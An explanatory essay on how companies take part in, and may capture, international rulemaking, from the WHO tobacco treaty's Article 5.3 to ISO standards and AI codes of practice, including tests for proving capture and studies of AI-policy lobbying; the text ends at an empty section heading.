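# Corporate capture of international rulemaking, from tobacco control to AI standards

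## How international rules are made and where companies take part

In international rulemaking, states, international organisations and private committees agree on rules that apply in more than one country. These rules cover matters as different as cigarette packet warnings and mobile phone radio signals. Few of them apply to companies directly. Usually, a government joins a treaty or adopts a published text, turns the content into national law and enforces it.

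Companies take part in almost every stage of international rulemaking, often because governments invite them. Capture occurs when a regulated industry acts to steer a rule or rule-making body away from the public interest and towards its own, so taking part is not in itself capture. Telling the two apart requires knowing where companies take part and what they can do there. Both depend on how a rule comes to bind companies in many countries. The four main routes are a treaty, an expert body that advises governments, a technical standard and a code of practice.

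### Treaties

A treaty binds the states that join it. Many treaties on health and the environment set broad duties and leave the detail to a Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of the member states, which decides how to carry out the treaty. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), in force since 2005, works this way. The agenda for its first COP session, in 2006, included drafting guidelines on the contents of tobacco products.

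That session also adopted rules of procedure, which appear in WHO's *Decisions and Ancillary Documents* (2007). Each party has one vote. The parties must try to reach consensus; if they fail, three quarters of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance. Proposals normally come from the parties, in writing. Other states, intergovernmental organisations and accredited nongovernmental organisations may attend public meetings as observers. They speak after the parties and cannot vote. When deciding whether to admit an organisation, the COP must take into account Article 5.3, which requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. The parties have since amended these rules several times. WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Possible amendments to the Rules of Procedure* (2023) quotes a later version that also lets the parties close a session to the general public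 while observers stay.

A company has no seat of its own here. It can seek observer status through a trade association or join a national delegation, which could give it far more influence. Under the 2006 rules, each party brings whatever advisers "it may require", and the head of delegation may designate an adviser to act as a representative. The rule on delegations does not restrict whom an adviser works for, so a company employee with no chance of observer status could, in principle, speak for a country. Months before the meeting, a company can also lobby the ministry that writes the delegation's instructions.

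### Expert bodies

An expert body cannot bind anyone, but it influences rules by supplying the facts governments start from. For example, a finding that a substance is safe below a certain dose can partly settle the limit before negotiators meet.

A recent example is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to follow principles that include independence and scientific rigour, and to elect two co-chairs. Member states approved the panel's 40 members in the Assembly by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Desmarais, 2026). According to the Secretary-General's statement, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* (United Nations), there were more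 than 2,600 candidates, and members serve in a personal capacity. The experts then write the reports. Who gives final approval varies between bodies; at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Companies take part in such a body through its members. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, though most members work at universities and research institutes. The company staff serve in a "personal capacity", which means that they do not speak for their employers. But they keep their jobs, which is a conflict of interest in the usual sense of a private interest that could affect how someone performs a public task, whether or not it does. A July 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) required candidates to disclose all such conflicts, but what is disclosed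 to the UN is not necessarily published. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first output. They contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes a searchable database of such declarations.

Companies can also influence rulemaking less visibly, through the evidence it relies on. The panel's report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them. Removing every company employee from the panel would not solve this problem. Tucker and colleagues, one of whom sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, add that none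 of this is evidence of capture.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is a published specification of how to make, test or manage a product or process. A committee usually writes it. Some standards, such as those for the dimensions of freight containers, look like pure engineering, but writing others involves choosing between competing interests.

The best-known publisher of international standards is the International Organization for Standardization, or ISO. Its members are national standards bodies, which may be government agencies or private organisations, and each chooses which committees to join. Participating members of a committee vote, while observing members can follow the work and comment. A new project needs the support of a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must also nominate experts. A working group then writes the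 draft, and its members act as independent experts, not national delegates. After the parent committee comments, the text goes to all ISO members for a three-month ballot and then a final yes-or-no vote. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

A company has no seat of its own at a treaty conference and must use someone else's, whereas the standards committee process was designed partly for company engineers. *Developing Standards within ISO*, a guide from ISO's American member, ANSI, explains that an industry sector or group typically starts the process by telling its national member that it needs a standard. Company staff can then join the working group that drafts the standard and the national committee that decides how their country votes.

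The Pacific Institute (2013) found that industry was the largest single group at international meetings of the ISO committee on environmental management, but made up only a third of participation. Consultants, registrars (the firms that certify compliance) and staff of standards bodies together made up almost 40 percent. The figures are old and cover one committee, but they count against the assumption that industry always has a majority. They may understate how many participants were working for companies, though, because the label "consultant" does not show who the client is.

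### Codes of practice

A code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet a legal duty or a public commitment. There is no standard procedure for writing one. A trade association may write a code for its members, or a regulator may publish a draft and invite comments. A public authority may also appoint independent experts to write the code and invite companies to debate the text. There may be no vote, because a company accepts a code by signing it.

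The need for signatures gives companies a kind of leverage that a treaty conference does not. A code achieves little if no large company signs it, so its drafters have reason to find out in advance what the companies will accept. This can produce a weak text, but it can also produce one that companies follow, whereas some treaties are not followed.

### How voluntary texts gain legal force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard simply because ISO has published it. Trade law and European law nevertheless give some standards considerable weight.

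Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis" for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows international standards and serves one of the objectives listed in the agreement is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted.

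A European regulation prevented Peruvian exporters from selling a Pacific species as "sardines", although a voluntary standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food-standards body of two UN agencies, allowed the name. According to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary by the US trade office (USTR), the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2002 that the regulation breached Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade because it did not use the Codex standard as a basis. The two sides settled the following year. A standard can count under the agreement even if the body behind it did not adopt it by consensus, according to a summary by InforMEA, a portal on environmental agreements.

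National law can go further than international standards. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, list several forms of flexibility. The duty to use standards "as a basis" for regulation begins only once a government decides to regulate, it does not require copying them word for word, and a country that seeks a higher level of protection may argue that the standard does not suit its aim. In the sardines case, the Appellate Body also required Peru, the complainant, to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate. In a later dispute, according to the commentary *Tuna* (2012), the Appellate Body refused to treat a text as an international standard because the body behind it was not open to all WTO members.

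Most of the pressure comes well before any ruling. By November 2012, governments had raised 364 concerns about one another's measures in the WTO committee responsible for the agreement, and Wijkström and McDaniels linked 129 of them to international standards. In around 90 percent of those, one member was challenging another for using or not using a standard. A ministry that departs from a standard can therefore expect to have to explain its decision.

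The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a standards body adopts at the European Commission's request, for the application of EU harmonisation law. Since 1985, EU product laws of this type have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to such standards. The Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission issues a request, and one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) develops the standard. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the law behind it, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

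Using the standard is voluntary, and the European Commission's page on harmonised standards notes that a company may use another technical solution to demonstrate compliance. But a company that does so gives up the presumption of conformity, so it has a strong reason to use the standard. Commission staff attend the committees only as observers, without a vote. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the required procedure and matches the law's essential requirements. Governments and the European Parliament can object after citation. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* explains that standing agreements also allow international standards from ISO to become European ones.

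Some codes work the same way. Under the EU AI Act, until a harmonised standard exists, the maker of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties.

### One limit, from treaty to test

An invented example shows how this division of labour can affect a rule. Suppose a treaty on food containers requires its parties to prevent the "harmful release" of a toxic metal from glazed cups. An expert panel advises on a safe amount, and the COP then decides that no cup may release more than 10 micrograms of the metal into a drink. Ministers announce the limit, and the COP leaves the test method to a standards committee.

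The committee has to decide how laboratories will measure "release". Its working group agrees to fill the cup with a weak acid, which stands in for fruit juice, and to measure the metal that dissolves. It still has to choose how long to wait. The limit is 10 micrograms whichever time it chooses. If a typical cup releases 6 micrograms in one hour and 18 in twenty-four, it would pass a one-hour test, and its maker could let the release rise by two thirds and still comply. The maker would have to cut the release by almost half to pass a twenty-four-hour test.

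Sampling matters as much. If nine cups in a batch of ten release 5 micrograms each and the tenth releases 40, the average is 8.5. If the limit is between 8.5 and 40 micrograms, the batch passes when the limit applies to the average but fails when it applies to every cup.

An engineer from a cup manufacturer can argue in good faith for the one-hour test because it is cheaper and most people finish a drink within the hour. A consumer group might answer that families leave juice standing overnight. A working group that few ministers or journalists follow decides which of these uses the law should protect, even though this is not a question of chemistry. Once the one-hour test is an international standard, a country that prefers the longer test may have to defend its choice at the WTO.

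Wijkström and McDaniels describe a European Union objection to a Mexican draft standard for glazed pottery, which set tighter limits on lead and cadmium than ISO's. The EU worried that Mexico would no longer accept test results obtained under the ISO standards. Mexico replied that it wanted a higher level of health protection. The case shows that an existing standard can be used to argue against stricter rules, but it does not show that manufacturers had made the ISO limits lax.

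### Why rule-makers ask companies at all

Cup makers have the release curves for their own glazes and the cups that a laboratory would need to test. They also know what a safer glaze costs and how often a kiln misfires. A committee without them might write a test method that no laboratory can repeat, or ban a harmless glaze. Regulators can buy products and hire chemists, but they seldom learn as much about a product as the manufacturer does by making it every day.

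The European Commission used this argument when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for stricter rules on the committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that applying this rule to the standards committee would exclude the providers of AI systems and deprive the work of "much needed technical industry expertise". The Commission was defending a process it oversees, but the difficulty is real. However, a company can provide test results or answer questions without also drafting the text or voting on it, so the committee's need for its data doesn't by itself justify giving it those roles.

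Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now help draft the codes of practice and standards that will apply to them. Could that role weaken international restraint on AI, meaning agreed limits, binding or not, on what companies or states may build, sell or do across borders? If so, which safeguards would help without cutting rule-makers off from knowledge that only the companies have?

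## What counts as capture and how it can be shown

An AI company that helps to draft a code has captured it only if the company steers the text away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture this way in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of studies on mostly American agencies, and also require that the steering be consistent or repeated and that the industry intend it.

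Several ordinary activities can look like capture from outside. For example, a committee has to choose a test for toxic metal in glazed cups. If manufacturers write to its members in favour of the lenient one-hour test, they are lobbying, which is an attempt to influence a decision and may fail. If the committee asks them for laboratory data, it is consulting them. A manufacturer that pays the chair for a favourable vote commits bribery, a form of corruption. If the committee picks the one-hour test because its own survey found that hardly anybody leaves juice standing in a cup, it agrees with the manufacturers. Lobbying, consultation and bribery can each lead to capture, but they amount to capture only if the chosen test protects people less well than it should and the manufacturers' efforts are part of the reason.

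Capture doesn't require a crime. In the volume's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suggest that outright purchase of influence is the exception in the United States and that implicit exchanges are more typical, for example through campaign contributions or the "revolving door" of jobs between agencies and companies.

### Why companies lobby and the public usually does not

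In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated the article with the phrase ever since.

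Stigler saw regulation as something an industry obtains from political parties in exchange for votes and resources. He thought an industry most wants protection from new rivals. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners preferred the quota, he argued, because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer to the business.

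Consumers put up with such arrangements partly because no one consumer would gain enough to make organising against them worthwhile. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than a large, scattered public.

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so society would come out $1 billion ahead. But each firm would still benefit from spending $10 million on lawyers, studies and lobbyists if their joint campaign had more than a 5 percent chance of stopping the rule. One firm might even pay the whole $50 million itself if that raised the chance by more than 25 percentage points.

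Nobody on the other side has a comparable reason to act. Reading the proposal and writing to the regulator would take an evening, which many people value at more than $20, and one letter is unlikely to change the outcome. The public could match the firms' budget for 50 cents a head, but somebody would have to collect that money from 100 million people, each of whom would get the $20 whether or not they paid. So only the firms lobby, and the regulator receives detailed evidence about the $1 billion cost and very little about the $2 billion benefit.

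This reasoning predicts who will lobby, but the regulator may still adopt the rule. A newspaper, a well-funded consumer group or an ambitious minister can take the public's side. Stigler himself wrote that not every large industry gets what it wants, and his own evidence was mixed. Consistent with his theory, US states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. His results on occupational licensing were weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier, but only 9 of the 22 relationships he estimated were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected.

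### A stricter test

Stigler proposed to deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss object that nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. To support a claim of capture, they ask for three things:

- a benchmark for the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong
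- a shift in policy away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants
- action by the industry, with that intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In the example of the five firms, the benchmark could be total benefits minus total costs, which favours the rule by $1 billion. If the regulator drops the rule, policy has moved away from the benchmark. A record of the firms' spending isn't enough to establish the third part. It would help to know that the regulator's staff had recommended the rule before the campaign began, and that the regulator took its reasons for dropping it from a study the firms had paid for. If a budget cut had already ended the proposal, the firms' spending didn't cause the outcome and the case isn't one of capture.

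In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new commission that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only an interested observer's prediction and no direct evidence of what the commission went on to do.

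The hardest part of showing capture is often defining the public interest against which policy is judged. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to define it by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by the calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one workable option is to take the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed and ask whether special interests have moved policy away from them. A treaty's stated objective could serve as the benchmark internationally, though an imperfect one, since companies may have influenced the objective too.

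Such a strict test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely document their influence for outsiders. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think people currently diagnose capture too often. Yackee (2022) gives another reason for caution in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, which draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. She argues that those who lose a policy fight apply the label differently from those who win. Still, precautions need not meet the same standard of proof as accusations, so a body can require its members to declare conflicts of interest without first showing that anyone has captured it.

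### Degrees and forms of capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement, and weak when it makes the rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. They express this in terms of a rule's benefits (B), its costs (K) and the loss due to capture (C). If any positive net benefit justifies a rule, capture is weak when B − K − C is above zero and strong when it is below zero.

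If a rule has benefits of $2 billion and costs of $1 billion, an exemption that destroys $600 million of the net benefit still leaves the public $400 million better off than with no rule. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. A loss of $1.2 billion would leave the public $200 million worse off than with no rule, which is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. However, the scale is little help in classifying cases where an industry prevents a rule altogether, because the outcome is the same as having no rule. Prevention could be the more important case for international restraint on AI, where many limits don't yet exist.

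Capture can also either add regulation or weaken it. Stigler was mainly concerned with industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call the reverse "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement, and they believe this kind is now more common.

Excess information can be a means of capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames the US Congress and courts for not requiring any filtering of what participants send to regulators, which encourages participants to send too much. In a shorter version of the article (2011), Wagner adds that the resulting decisions become obscure to all but the best-informed insiders. Even if every document is accurate, a consumer group with two staff members can't read 10,000 pages before the deadline, while a company can hire people to do so.

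Cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, works through regulators' own beliefs. Officials who come to see the world as the industry does may sincerely think they serve the public by doing what the industry wants. This is plausible in a field where officials and company staff attend the same conferences and studied with the same professors, but it is very hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test here, so a general change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about.

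### What changes across borders

Most of this theory is based on national agencies, which answer to one legislature and one set of courts. An international committee may answer to dozens of governments that disagree about what the public interest is. The people who would benefit from a rule are also more scattered, and following a committee that meets in several countries costs far more than $20.

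Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), argue that capture is most likely when a closed group makes the rules. They argue that open meetings and fair procedures reduce the risk but are not enough, and that people outside the industry must also know what is at stake and have the resources to take part. By that standard, a nongovernmental organisation's right to observe a meeting does little to prevent capture if the organisation cannot afford to send anyone.

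Companies from different countries may also want different rules. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies that set international accounting and product standards. They found that firms had more influence when their national standards system fitted well with the international one, which let them hear of proposals early and present a single position. American firms, whose domestic system for product standards is fragmented, tended to have less influence over international product standards than European firms. This complicates any claim that "industry" has captured a standard, since the losers may be companies too. A government may also promote its own firms' preferred text because it wants exports, which makes it harder to tell whether the firms or the government caused the result.

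Companies can also leave a jurisdiction, or threaten to. Stigler observed that regulating only one part of an integrated market is impossible because business moves to the rest. An international rule can cover the rest too, which gives companies a reason to resist it or to seek a lenient one that replaces stricter national rules. They can also try venue shifting, taking an issue to a different ministry, court or international body where they expect a better result. Counting lobbying meetings at one body would miss these tactics.

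### Hard cases

Sometimes an industry is right about the policy it wants. If the policy it gets does not move away from the public interest, the industry's satisfaction is not evidence of capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Many scholars have called this capture, but Moss and Carpenter report that a closer historical study found essentially no evidence for it. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners, who wanted to keep costs down and reception clear. Profiting from a rule the public needs is not suspicious in itself either. DuPont, for example, may have profited from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

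Strict rules that shut out smaller rivals are a harder case. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of work by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the example of US requirements to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Large, established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. A $5 million safety assessment would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $10 million.

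*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Dickinson expects laws written for a particular technology to favour incumbents, because they are the best organised companies when the laws are written, and he would rather rely on general law such as liability for harm. The concern is reasonable, but nearly any fixed cost burdens small firms more heavily. Showing capture would require evidence that large firms pushed for the burden and that a cheaper requirement would have protected the public equally well. Regulation also does not always favour large firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, which Stigler attributed to the political strength of small firms.

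A government may also weaken a rule for its own reasons, such as jobs, tax revenue or military advantage. Moss and Carpenter discuss the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and became a standard example of capture. Industry did influence the agency, but some of the pressure to favour industry came from voters and from legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. A rule that is weak because of the government's own aims may harm the public just as much, but it is not a case of capture, and excluding companies from meetings would not fix it. The two causes often mix, because what companies tell a ministry may shape the minister's view of the national interest.

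### Attempts to measure it in AI policy

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to map capture in AI. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and the revolving door to standard-setting by industry consortia and moves to countries with weak enforcement. It identifies 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

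Researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a set that they and their colleagues had collected because it dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second.

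Two researchers read each article independently. At first, they identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms in another 44, and none of the same mechanisms in the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a legitimate way to refine categories, but the initial disagreement suggests that a different pair might have reached a different total.

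The larger difficulty is that many of the instances Birhane and colleagues count do not show capture as they define it. In a plain-language summary, they describe corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. One of the most common categories covers violations and contentious readings of existing law, such as copyright law, but breaking a rule does not in itself show influence over it. Another mechanism is a government's adoption of industry arguments, which on the stricter test would count only if industry action had changed the government's position. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not quantify how much capture occurs, and it is most useful as a list of places to look for it.

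In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked more closely at one channel, the written comments that US agencies often invite from the public before making rules. They collected 40 such proceedings related to AI and, after removing short and duplicate submissions, analysed 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and it found more than 80 percent of the citations that human annotators had marked.

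Businesses cited less evidence in these comments than other groups did, whereas we would expect them to cite more if they were using the comments to overwhelm regulators with evidence. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and those from trade associations contained about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work, and they included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

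That correction is useful but limited. Wagner's concern is volume, which the study partly excludes by comparing comments of equal length and leaving out supplementary attachments. The study also can't show what effect the comments had, since many of the proceedings have not led to a regulation. Companies have other ways to reach officials, and a firm that can get a private meeting may not need to submit comments with footnotes.

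Interviews can reveal some of those less visible channels. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 with policy experts, mostly in the United States and none then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in 9. These counts reflect what the experts noticed and provide little evidence of how well each method worked.

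Most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. When they worried about capture, most feared weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that protect incumbents. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Harm prevention came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than 7. People who disagree about what a rule is for can reasonably disagree about whether an industry has weakened it.

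### Questions to ask of each case

Comparing successive drafts can show that a text became weaker, as critics say of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but a first draft is not necessarily the right benchmark and a later change may have several causes. The same questions therefore apply to tobacco, medicines, chemicals, telecommunications and AI:

1. What was the rule meant to achieve, and who decided that?
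2. Did the text or its enforcement fall short of that aim, in a direction the industry wanted?
3. What did the industry do, and what evidence is there that rule-makers would otherwise have decided differently?
4. Could good evidence or a government's own interests explain the result equally well?
5. Did rule-makers need knowledge that only the companies had, and could they have obtained it without giving them a part in the decision?

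## Article 5.3: keeping the tobacco industry out of tobacco policy

Article 5.3 of the FCTC requires governments to protect their tobacco policy from the tobacco industry, although governments usually consult the industries they regulate. The parties to the treaty have since adopted guidelines that interpret this duty largely as an exclusion rule, which keeps an industry out of making policy about itself rather than only requiring disclosure. The article itself does not mention exclusion. The parties reached that position gradually, after the companies' own papers became public.

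### What the companies' documents showed

Lawsuits in the United States, including one that Minnesota settled in 1998, led to the release of millions of pages of confidential tobacco company documents. In October 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO's director-general, appointed four outside experts to search them for attempts to undermine WHO's work on tobacco. Their report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), concluded that the companies had tried to subvert that work for many years, mostly out of sight.

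In November 1988, top executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, to plan the following year. Their plan listed 26 threats to the industry worldwide, and WHO's tobacco programme came first. In a January 1989 paper, the company wrote that it aimed to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" WHO's initiatives. Philip Morris worked through its food subsidiaries, business associations and seemingly independent institutes, some of which gained access to health ministers and UN delegates. The plan appears to have lasted only a year, though parts of it continued well into the 1990s.

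Another tobacco industry operation targeted a body that sets international standards. Tobacco growers used fungicides called EBDCs, and evidence was mounting that their common breakdown product causes cancer. A joint expert meeting of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had to decide whether any level of intake was safe. CORESTA, a tobacco industry research organisation, hired Gaston Vettorazzi, a former WHO pesticide official, to review the evidence. Industry scientists edited his reviews, which he sent to the expert meeting under the name of a toxicology centre, without mentioning CORESTA. WHO then asked him to be a temporary adviser to the same meeting. CORESTA paid him nearly $100,000 over two years for this work, and nobody told WHO. In 1993 the experts set a safe intake level, in line with his reviews but not with the conclusions of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

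Under the stricter test of capture, the industry's action and intent are clear here, but its effect is not. There were too few records of the meeting for the committee to tell whether Vettorazzi had changed the outcome, and it could not say whether the pesticides were safe.

Internal documents can also overstate a campaign's success, because staff and consultants want to impress whoever pays them. In a 1991 document, British American Tobacco (BAT) credited Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, with persuading WHO's regional office for the Americas to drop tobacco from its priorities that year. An official there denied that Dietrich had any influence over tobacco policy, and Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him. In swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*, David Davies, a Philip Morris vice-president, said the documents did not show that the company had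 obstructed WHO, though he conceded that it had probably been "too aggressive" in the past.

The documents are therefore better evidence of intent and hidden payments than of changed decisions. The committee still thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had done significant harm, because a limited search had found so much.

### From disclosure to a treaty duty

The first remedies relied mostly on disclosure. The committee made 58 recommendations. WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001) describes an early result, a form on which prospective experts and advisers must declare their interests. The committee also proposed that governments discuss whether they had adequate ways to reveal national delegates' ties to tobacco companies. WHO was still talking to the industry. It invited selected companies to tell its scientific advisers about changes to their products, and two companies presented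 their views on regulation in early 2001.

In May 2001, WHO's member states responded to the report with World Health Assembly resolution 54.18, *Transparency in tobacco control process*. They urged governments to be alert to further subversion by the industry and aware of any affiliations between it and their own delegates, but did not ask governments to exclude anyone.

Before the first negotiating session on the FCTC, in October 2000, WHO held two days of public hearings and received 514 written submissions, as WHO (2001) reported to the assembly. Companies also worked less openly. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, analysed 1,366 industry documents and found that BAT kept questioning WHO's authority to negotiate such a treaty, even though two legal analyses it had commissioned accepted that WHO could. According to Tobacco Tactics'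 *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, consultants told Philip Morris that it could not realistically derail the treaty but could influence the text, partly by working with governments that had tobacco interests.

A draft by the chair of the negotiations would have required parties to "avoid harmful interference by the tobacco industry". Gregory Jacob, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, reports in *Administering the Mark of Cain* (2018) that many delegations found this too strong, particularly those whose constitutions give everyone with a lawful interest a part in public decisions. He wrote the paper with support from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank. Jacob describes the final wording as softer, and it does add a reference to national law. But it is also broader, because a government no longer has to find that interference is "harmful" before the duty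 applies. Jacob adds that no delegation suggested that Article 5.3 would ban the industry from policymaking.

### What the article requires

The final text of Article 5.3 requires governments, when setting and implementing public health policies on tobacco control, to act "in accordance with national law" to protect those policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry".

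The duty falls on the parties to the treaty, which numbered 183 in March 2026 according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it does not have this duty. Companies don't have it either, so a cigarette manufacturer that lobbies a minister does not breach Article 5.3, but the government might if it fails to protect its policy. Because the treaty binds the whole state, the duty applies to a finance ministry working on tobacco control as much as to a health ministry.

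Article 5.3 protects health policy on tobacco, from the first draft of a warning label to its enforcement. A programme to help farmers export more tobacco leaf arguably falls outside it. A tobacco tax is harder to classify, since it both raises revenue and reduces smoking. The treaty defines the industry as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers, which leaves out farmers.

The word "shall" makes Article 5.3 an obligation, but "act to protect" lets each government choose how to meet it. One might refuse all meetings with the industry, while another might hold them and publish the minutes. The reference to national law is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, it excuses a government only from steps that its constitution forbids, such as denying a hearing to a business that a new regulation would close. On a wider reading, any ordinary law that requires consultation with affected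 companies would take precedence, so a parliament could weaken the duty by passing such a law.

### The legal standing of the guidelines

The COP unanimously adopted guidelines on Article 5.3 in 2008, as Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022) note in *Norms, rules and policy tools*. Much of what people attribute to the article comes from these guidelines. For example, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* presents the article itself as recognising a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, but the phrase appears only in the guidelines.

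WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* mostly say what the parties "should" do, and only encourage them to apply the text as far as their national law allows. The parties left open the possibility of a protocol on Article 5.3, a further treaty that would bind those who joined it, but they have not adopted one.

The guidelines still carry some legal weight. *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Burci, 2020) explains that they are not binding but arguably count as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Anyone interpreting a treaty must take such agreements into account. A judge deciding whether a government had acted to protect its policy could therefore consult the guidelines on what protection normally involves, without treating every recommendation as binding.

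Campaigners often go further. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argues that parties must take the guidelines into account to perform the treaty in good faith, which is close to Burci's view. Corporate Accountability claims in *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference* (2025) that Article 5.3 and its guidelines, together with parts of a related protocol, bar the industry from any role in policymaking. This overstates the text, which allows some contact.

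Courts have been cautious too. In 2014 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation sued its government over contacts with tobacco companies, including a private meeting with the finance minister. The court found that such informal meetings did not breach the treaty, although Jacob reports that the government later severely restricted them. In 2015 an Indian court held that the guidelines did not bar officials from attending industry-sponsored conferences. The treaty as a whole can have more force where a constitution makes treaties part of national law. *The impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* describes how Kenya's Court of Appeal relied on the FCTC when it rejected BAT's challenge to a compulsory payment by tobacco companies, though that dispute concerned a different article.

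### Four principles and eight recommendations

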